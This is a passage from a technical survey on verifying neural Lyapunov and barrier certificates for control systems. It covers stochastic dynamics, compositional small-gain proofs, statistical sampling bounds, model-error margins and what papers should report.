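The paper shows that the computation per update is polynomial in the number of state variables. But it is also proportional to the number of pieces in the enclosure, and the analysis takes that number as given. A flat plane needs few pieces, and on the largest benchmarks the method split along only two variables. A curved boundary in nine dimensions could need far more pieces.

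### Systems with random disturbances

Kong and colleagues apply certified training to *stochastic differential equations*, which describe systems continuously disturbed by random noise. As in the discrete-time method of Badings and colleagues, the certificate's value must fall on average until the system reaches its goal. The certificate guarantees a 95% probability of reaching the goal safely only if its value on the unsafe set is at least 20 times the highest value allowed on the initial set.

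The noise affects the average rate of change of V through V's curvature. For example, if a variable x shrinks at a rate of x and receives noise of strength sx, and V(x) = x², the shrinking contributes −2x² to the rate of change and the noise contributes s²x². V then falls on average only if s² is below 2, whereas without noise it always falls. Because the condition involves second derivatives, ReLU networks are unsuitable, and Kong and colleagues use smooth activation functions. They build a second network that computes the average rate of change from the same weights, so that bound propagation can handle it like any other network.

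To limit the number of boxes, the method splits only the worst ones at each refinement and merges neighbouring boxes that satisfy the condition by a wide margin. It can also start with a low probability and raise it in steps.

Their main test system is *geometric Brownian motion*, in which both the drift and the noise grow in proportion to the state. They can add variables to it without changing the type of equation, which makes this close to the controlled experiment that Cersyve-9 doesn't provide. (It measures the cost of a proof, though, and not the rarity of counterexamples.) Averages over five runs, for a guarantee of 95%, were:

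| State variables | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 min |
| 4 | 61,228 | 1.2 h |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 h |

On average, each added variable multiplied the time by about 20. At that rate, six variables would take nearly four weeks. Kong and colleagues put the method's practical limit at five variables. The earlier method they tested, which trains on samples first and checks afterwards, ran out of memory with three variables.

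Training time also depends heavily on the type of system. Training a controller and a certificate together for a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables took 23 hours, about 130 times as long as training the certificate for three-variable Brownian motion.

### Conditions that hold for any weights

A network can also have a form that satisfies some conditions whatever its weights are. Neither training nor verification then has to deal with them. Shi and colleagues build their neural Lyapunov function from an ordinary network φ and a trainable matrix R:

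W(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(aI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

Here x* is the rest point, a is a small positive number, I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. At x*, both terms are zero. Anywhere else, multiplying x − x* by aI + RᵀR gives a non-zero vector, because all the matrix's eigenvalues are at least a. The second term is therefore positive, and the first can't be negative. It remains to verify only that W decreases and that the state stays in the domain.

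This form has kinks where an absolute value reaches zero. They are harmless in discrete time, but in continuous time W has to be differentiable. Li and colleagues note that this requirement makes it harder to build positivity into a network, so they leave a small region around the rest point out of the proof.

A similar construction guarantees constraint satisfaction. If N is any network and we define V(x) = max{h(x), N(x)}, then V(x) ≤ 0 implies h(x) ≤ 0, so no constraint counterexamples can exist. This loses little accuracy, because the exact Hamilton-Jacobi value function is never below h either. However, no general network form guarantees forward invariance for arbitrary dynamics, because invariance depends on where the dynamics take each state.

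### One certificate per subsystem

All the methods so far cover the state space of the whole system. Suppose the system consists of ten pendulums, with 20 state variables in total, and the verifier needs 20 cells per variable. Checking the whole system at once needs 20²⁰ cells, or about 10²⁶. If the pendulums don't affect each other, ten separate checks in two dimensions need only 10 × 400 = 4,000 cells.

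If the pendulums do affect each other, the next state of one depends on the states of its neighbours. Each check then has to cover the neighbours' variables too:

| Each pendulum depends on | Variables per check | Cells for ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| no other | 2 | 4,000 |
| one other | 4 | 1.6 million |
| two others | 6 | 640 million |
| all nine others | 20 | 10²⁷ |

An outside disturbance on each pendulum adds at least one variable to each check, and each added variable multiplies the number of cells by 20. The saving therefore depends on the number of neighbours and not on the size of the whole system. If every pendulum affects every other, decomposition increases the work, because we do the full check ten times.

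Separate certificates also need a condition that stops the subsystems from amplifying each other's disturbances. Zhou and colleagues use a *small-gain condition*. Each subsystem i has its own Lyapunov function Wᵢ, and at every step

Wᵢ(next state of i) ≤ sum over j of γᵢⱼ Wⱼ(xⱼ) + ψ|dᵢ|

where j runs over i itself and its neighbours. The number γᵢⱼ, called a gain, limits the influence of j on i, and the last term limits the effect of the outside disturbance dᵢ. The small-gain condition requires the gains of each subsystem to add up to at most 1 − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

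To see why this is enough, let M(t) be the largest of all the values Wᵢ at time t, and let D be the largest disturbance. Every Wⱼ on the right-hand side is at most M(t), so M(t+1) ≤ (1 − ε)M(t) + ψD. Repeating this step gives

M(t) ≤ (1 − ε)ᵗ M(0) + ψD/ε

The effect of the starting state dies out, and the effect of the disturbances stays bounded. The bound doesn't depend on the number of subsystems, so a disturbance can't build up along a chain of any length.

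If two pendulums each have a gain of 0.6 on themselves and 0.3 from the other, and start with W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 0.2, then after one step W₁ is at most 0.66 and W₂ is at most 0.42. The second pendulum may swing more because the first disturbs it, but the larger of the two values has fallen. If the gain from the other were 0.5, each pendulum's gains would sum to 1.1, and the bound would allow both values to grow by 10% per step.

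A sum above 1 can result from badly scaled functions even when the system is stable. Suppose that the first pendulum has gains of 0.5 from itself and 1 from the second, while the second has gains of 0.1 from the first and 0.5 from itself. The first pendulum's gains add up to 1.5. If we multiply W₂ by three, the gain from the second to the first drops to 0.33 and the gain in the other direction rises to 0.3. The sums are then 0.83 and 0.8, both below 1.

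Zhou and colleagues train the gains along with the certificates and rescale them so that each sum is exactly 1 − ε. The small-gain condition then holds by construction, and the verifier only has to check the inequality for each subsystem. That check covers only an operating region, and none of their conditions keeps the subsystems inside it, so a complete proof also needs a check like the one Li and colleagues require for a box.

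### Reusing a subsystem's proof

The inequality for a subsystem involves only its own dynamics and certificate and its neighbours' certificates, so a check that has passed also covers any other subsystem for which these are the same. Zhou and colleagues use this to train and verify certificates for large systems. Their example with the most state variables is a simulated power grid with 50 inverters and 150 variables, three per inverter. Training and verification took about 18 minutes, compared with 15 for ten inverters. When they trained and verified every inverter separately, even the ten-inverter grid exceeded the four-hour limit.

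The results for a line of cars were similar. Ten cars and 50 cars both took about 18 minutes, because the larger system contains hardly any new kinds of subsystem. The figure of 150 variables therefore measures how often the same small proof applies, and doesn't mean that a verifier covered a 150-dimensional space. (As printed, the theorem for reusing certificates assigns each subsystem of the new system to a different one in the verified system, which is impossible if the new system is larger. The argument works as long as each subsystem's surroundings match a case already checked, even if several match the same one.)

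Real cars differ in their parameters, and Zhou and colleagues handle this when the next state is a weighted sum of fixed functions, with the parameters as the weights. If each certificate is a convex function, checking the most extreme parameter combinations is enough. The next state for any combination in between is an average of the next states for the extreme ones, and a convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values. With p independent parameters there are 2ᵖ extreme combinations, so this works for a few parameters but not for dozens.

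A system can also be extended without re-proving the old part, as long as the old part doesn't depend on the new one. For example, if each driver in a line of cars reacts only to the car in front, adding cars at the back doesn't invalidate the existing certificates. When Zhou and colleagues added five cars to a line of five, reusing the existing certificates cut verification time from 236 to 61 seconds. Total time fell by only 12%, because training took far longer than verification.

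### Certificates in sequence

We can also divide the task into stages instead of dividing up the variables, as *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal et al., 2024) does. For a pendulum, one certificate might prove that the rod swings up from hanging to within 0.5 radians of upright, and another that it then settles at the top. The two proofs combine if every state in which the first stage can end is in the set that the second certificate covers.

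Each certificate then has less to prove, so a small network may be enough. But every check still involves all the state variables, so a sequence doesn't reduce the dimension of each check the way separate subsystems do. The handover condition also has to hold everywhere. If the first stage can end in even one state outside the second set, the combined proof doesn't cover the trajectories that pass through that state.

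### When decomposition fails

Some systems have no useful division into parts. The joints of a robot arm all affect each other, so a separate check for each joint would still involve the states of the whole arm. In a cart-pole, only the movement of the cart keeps the pole upright, so a certificate for the pole that treats the cart as an outside disturbance can't succeed.

A constraint can also link parts that are otherwise independent. Two drones may fly without affecting each other, but whether they collide depends on both positions. If we give each drone its own corridor and prove that it stays inside, the checks stay small, but we rule out every safe flight in which the corridors would cross. A joint certificate for each pair of drones allows these flights but doubles the number of variables per check. With six variables per drone and 20 cells per variable, one pair needs about 4 × 10¹⁵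 cells.

The small-gain bound limits how far each car can drift from its intended position after a disturbance. It proves safety only if this distance is smaller than the gap between the cars. If the bound is too loose, we can increase the gaps or train for smaller gains. Smaller gains require a controller that reacts less to neighbouring cars, which may make it worse at following them.

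## What can be claimed when counterexamples cannot be ruled out

If the verifier times out and the system doesn't split into parts, we can still test the certificate on random samples and bound how common failures are. This bound is probabilistic, so it guarantees less than a proof. A proof is also conditional, because it applies to a model of the system rather than the system itself.

### What a million clean samples show

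Suppose that a condition fails on a share p of the distribution we sample from. The probability that N independent samples all pass is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. If N samples show no failure, we can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failing share is below 3/N. A certificate with a larger failing share would pass such a test at most 5% of the time.

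For a million samples, the bound is 3 in a million, however many state variables there are. But with more variables, a failing region that takes up the same share of the state space can have a much larger radius. For uniform samples from [−1, 1]^d, the table shows the radius of the largest failing ball the bound allows and the number of clean samples needed to reduce that radius to 0.1.

| State variables | Radius after a million clean samples | Samples for a radius of 0.1 |
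|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 382 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 37 million |
| 12 | 0.68 | 9 × 10^15 |

With twelve variables, the condition could fail throughout a ball about two-thirds as wide as the whole box.

The samples should come from the claimed set, as in a search for counterexamples. If the set fills 0.02% of the domain, only about 200 of a million uniform samples land in it, and even if none of those fail, 1.5% of the set could still fail.

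We also have to decide whether a sample is a state or a trajectory. In the one-variable example that multiplied x by 0.99, invariance failed at 0.5% of the states, but 25% of the starting states led to a violation. To bound the fraction of starting states that lead to a violation, we draw starting states and simulate each one. A thousand simulations of 100 steps count as 1,000 samples, not 100,000, because the states along a trajectory aren't independent.

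### Why the test needs fresh samples

The bound assumes that we fixed the certificate before drawing the test samples. If we instead train until none of the 10,000 training states fails, training guarantees that they pass, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all states fail. A large enough network could satisfy the condition at all 10,000 states and violate it almost everywhere else.

Stored counterexamples are even less suitable. The search found them by following gradients, so they aren't independent samples from any distribution we would want to make a claim about, and training has corrected the certificate at exactly these states.

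If a test on fresh samples finds failures, we can add them to the training data, but the next certificate must be tested on a new batch. Repeating this process also makes it more likely that a bad certificate will pass by luck. If 20 successive certificates are all bad and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

To correct for this, we can divide the 5% among the tests. With 20 tests, each gets 0.25%, and the bound becomes 6/N instead of 3/N. If we don't know the number of tests in advance, we can give test k a share of 5%/(k(k+1)), since these shares never add up to more than 5%. The bound for the fifteenth test is then 8.5/N, so that test needs about three times as many samples to reach the same bound as a single uncorrected test.

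### Learning from the trajectories that support the claim

Fresh samples are easy to obtain in simulation but hard to obtain if each one is a run of a real machine. The *scenario approach*, a branch of optimisation theory, allows the same samples to be used for both training and the guarantee. It computes a solution from randomly sampled constraints and bounds the probability that the solution violates a newly sampled one. *Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) applies this approach to neural certificates.

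The bound depends on the size of a *compression set*, a subset of the training trajectories from which the algorithm would have produced exactly the same certificate. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 trajectories affected the result, and we draw one more. If about 10 of the 1,001 trajectories matter, the last one drawn has about a 1% chance of being among them. A new trajectory that violates the certificate would have changed the result if it had been used in training, so it must be one that matters. The probability of a violation is therefore at most about 1%, averaged over the random draws. The theorem turns this average into a bound that holds with a chosen confidence.

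To keep the compression set small, the algorithm trains on the worst trajectory in a small working set. It adds another trajectory only if that trajectory has at least as high a loss and its gradient conflicts with the current one. If violations remain, it discards the working set and restarts on the rest of the data. Discarded trajectories still count towards the compression set, so discarding them loosens the bound.

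Only the starting states are random here, drawn independently from a distribution over the initial set. The bound covers a new trajectory whose starting state is drawn from the same distribution, for a fixed number of steps T. It doesn't cover every state. It also doesn't extend beyond T steps, because the certificate's value V may rise slightly at each step. If V is at most −0.5 on the initial set and at least 0.5 on the unsafe set, and T is 100, V may rise by just under 0.01 per step. V then stays below 0.5 for 100 steps, but the system could become unsafe later.

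In one experiment, Rickard and colleagues trained a safety certificate for a linear system with eight state variables on 1,000 trajectories. With 99.999% confidence, the probability that a new trajectory violates the certificate was at most 1.9%, averaged over five repetitions. Training took 0.27 seconds. For a two-variable system, the bound was weaker, at 5.2%, and training took over two hours, probably because the system's trajectories first move towards the unsafe set and then away from it. The bound depends on how hard the certificate is to learn, and that difficulty doesn't necessarily increase with the number of variables.

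A simpler alternative is to train on 500 of the trajectories and test on the other 500. If there are no failures in the test, the bound at the same confidence is 2.3%, which is better than 5.2% and only slightly worse than 1.9%. Reusing the training data therefore isn't always worth the extra effort, although a certificate trained on half the data is more likely to fail the test.

The bound can also be very loose. When the unsafe set was enlarged so that some trajectories entered it, the algorithm had to discard many trajectories, and the bound rose to 38.8%, although only 1.1% of new trajectories were unsafe. Counting the unsafe trajectories, without training a certificate, gave a bound of 4.2%.

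The eight-variable result also has a gap. The theorem assumes that V has the right sign everywhere on the initial and unsafe sets, but the training checks this only at a fixed collection of points. The probability bound doesn't cover sign errors between those points. Even a grid with ten points per axis would have 100 million points in eight dimensions.

### Systems with six and nine state variables

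Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test value functions from DeepReach, a toolbox that trains a network to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation over a finite time. They draw starting states from the claimed safe set, simulate each one under the learned policy and count the failures. If k of N simulations fail, the failing share is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

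sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. For k = 0, this is the zero-failure bound. At 95% confidence, one failure raises it from 3/N to 4.7/N, and ten failures raise it to 17/N.

*Conformal prediction* also leads to this formula. It scores each simulation, here by how close it came to a violation, and relies on a new simulation's score being equally likely to take any rank among all N + 1 scores. Lin and Bansal prove that the method's standard form, split conformal prediction, reduces to a scenario problem. A conformal guarantee and a scenario guarantee from the same simulations therefore count as one piece of evidence.

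Their largest example has three cars that must not collide, with nine state variables. Their earlier method, from *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), shrinks the claimed set until no sampled simulation fails, so a few outliers can remove much of it. Allowing some failures increased the set's volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safety level fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. The set is 45% larger, but the bound allows 26 times as many failures, which is a serious drawback if each failure is a collision.

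Retraining the value function on simulated outcomes can also enlarge the safe set. For a rocket landing with six state variables, retraining increased the set's volume at a 99.99% safety level from 0.334 to 0.366. With no-go zones added, the original network had no usable safe set at that level, while the retrained network had one with a volume of 0.19.

All these results use β = 10^−16, which takes about 12 times as many samples as 95% confidence. At this confidence level, we could compare a million candidate sets on the same samples and still have at most a 1 in 10 billion chance that any of the bounds is wrong. The simulations don't include worst-case disturbances, which Lin and Bansal leave to future work.

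### When a probability is enough

Supporters of statistical guarantees point out that the number of samples needed for a given failing share doesn't depend on the number of state variables. The method also needs only a simulator or recorded runs, not the system's equations. *CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) adds that formal verifiers often compute overly conservative bounds, and instead uses conformal prediction to check control barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations.

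An adversary or an unusual situation may produce the rare state that the samples missed. The risk depends on how far actual use differs from the test. If no group of states is more than K times as likely in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most K times the tested bound. For K = 100, a tested bound of 3 in a million becomes 3 in 10,000. This bound does not apply when an adversary can choose the state, because no such K exists.

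All one million simulated trajectories of the twelve-variable quadrotor from the section on searching converged. If they were independent, we can claim with 95% confidence that the controller fails to converge from at most about 3 in a million random starting states. We still can't claim that the certificate is valid, because gradient search found counterexamples to it.

The objection is particularly strong for safety filters. A filter overrides another policy only when the next state would leave the claimed set, so it always takes over close to the boundary. If this boundary layer makes up 1% of the set, a failure rate of 3 in a million over the whole set could be as high as 3 in 10,000 in the layer, since all the failures could lie there. The other policy may also return repeatedly to the same part of the boundary. A proof of forward invariance covers any such policy. However, if a system's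 starting states do come from a known distribution, the statistical claim may be enough for its users.

We can also turn clean samples into a claim about every state by adding a margin. If every sample has g(x) ≤ −m, where g is the measure of violation defined earlier and L is its Lipschitz constant, any counterexample must be surrounded by a ball of radius m/L that contains no samples, because g is above −m throughout it. If N samples would hit a ball of that size with the chosen confidence, we can claim with the same confidence that no counterexample exists. In the box [−1, 1]^d with m/L = 0.1, allowing for balls cut off by a corner, this takes about 1,500 samples for two variables, 2.4 billion for six and 4 × 10^19 for twelve.

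Rickard and colleagues compared their compression method with one of this kind by Nejati and colleagues. On a two-variable motor, the older method used 257,149 samples to show with 99% confidence that the system is always safe. The compression method used 1,000 samples but allowed a 1% risk. On a four-variable system, the older method's confidence was only 10^−30, too low to be useful.

### A proof covers only the model

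Seven of the nine proofs by Yang and colleagues are about a neural approximation of the system, since only the double integrator and lane keeping have both linear dynamics and a linear constraint. They acknowledge the mismatch with real robots but argue that the benchmark is still valid because every method can work with the same approximate system. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but the proofs still don't apply to the original systems. They trained the dynamics networks to minimise average squared error, which doesn't limit the largest error.

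With a bound on the largest error, we can extend the proof to the real system. Let f̂ be the model, and suppose that f(x) and f̂(x) are never more than ε apart in the domain. If L_V is a Lipschitz constant of the certificate, then

V(f(x)) ≤ V(f̂(x)) + L_V · ε

The verifier must therefore prove the stronger condition that V(f̂(x)) ≤ −L_V · ε whenever V(x) ≤ 0. For L_V = 2 and ε = 0.005, the margin is 0.01. The real next state must also stay in the domain, so the modelled next state must lie inside the domain, at least ε from its edge. If the constraint function is also approximate, with an error of at most ε_h, the modelled constraint value must be at most −ε_h throughout the claimed set.

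A system can meet the margin only if it moves far enough back into the set at each step. In the one-variable system without its fault, the model multiplies x by 0.9 at each step. For the set |x| ≤ c, the real next state can be as far out as 0.9c + ε, so the set is invariant only if c is at least 10ε. If the constraint is |x| ≤ 1, the proof holds for errors of up to 0.1, or only 0.01 if the factor is 0.99. Shrinking the set lowers this limit, because the inward step shrinks with it.

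The margin also depends on how the error is measured. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) defines ε as the largest error in any single variable and treats it as a bounded disturbance added to the network's output. With six variables, the true and predicted next states can then be up to √6 · ε apart, so if L_V is defined for Euclidean distance, the margin is about 2.4 times as large. Treating the disturbance as extra inputs to the verifier would avoid this increase, but it would double the number of variables in the check.

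We can handle controller error in the same way. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) trains a network to imitate a controller that is too slow to run directly. If the network's output is off by at most δ, and the next state changes by at most L_u per unit change in the control input, the error in the next state is at most L_u · δ. The method first fixes the allowed error, then makes the original controller robust to it, and finally trains the network to stay within it.

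Proving the error bound is the hard part. If we know the equations, a verifier can compare them with the network over the whole domain, but if we have only measurements, we need an assumption about how the system behaves between the measured points. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) combines Lyapunov analysis with rigorous error estimates for a learned model, and *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes using Lipschitz-based bounds to connect learned models with SMT verification.

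If the model's error at a measured state is at most e, the error at a distance r from that state is at most e + (L_f + L_f̂) · r, where L_f and L_f̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the system and the model. If e = 0.002 and the constants sum to 3, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.005 requires a measurement within 0.001 of every state. On a uniform grid over [−1, 1]^d, that takes 2 million measurements for two state variables and 2 × 10^20 for six. Proving the model's accuracy from data alone can therefore be as hard as proving the certificate by sampling. If we instead estimate the error bound from random test runs, the final claim is statistical, even if the verifier returns "verified".

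### What to report

A statistical claim could read: "In a million fresh 100-step simulations, with starting states drawn uniformly from the claimed set, the system never broke the constraint. With 95% confidence, fewer than 3 in a million such simulations would do so." For readers to be able to judge a claim of either kind, a paper should state:

- **The domain.** This means the range of every state variable, any region left out around the rest point, and whether the proof shows that the next state stays in the domain.
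- **The dynamics model and its error.** The paper should name the equations or network the verifier used, the time step and the error bound, including how that bound was measured and whether it comes from a proof, a Lipschitz assumption or tests. The same applies to an approximate constraint.
- **The conditions checked.** The exact inequalities matter, including margins and any time limit. A certificate for 100 steps is a weaker result than forward invariance.
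- **The verifier's status and tolerance.** Each condition needs its own result of "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", with the numerical precision and time limit. For "unknown", the share of the domain still unsettled is useful as well.
- **The size of the certified set.** A volume depends on the chosen domain, so it helps to add the share of safe states that the certificate recognises, and how the team decided which states are safe.
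- **The number of random seeds.** A proof for one network is valid however many other runs failed, but a claim about the training method needs the success rate and the spread over several runs.
- **The sampling distribution, if the claim is statistical.** The paper should also give the number of samples and failures, the confidence level, whether a sample is a state or a trajectory, and how many earlier certificates the team tested on the same samples. Results from gradient search belong in a separate count, because they aren't random samples.
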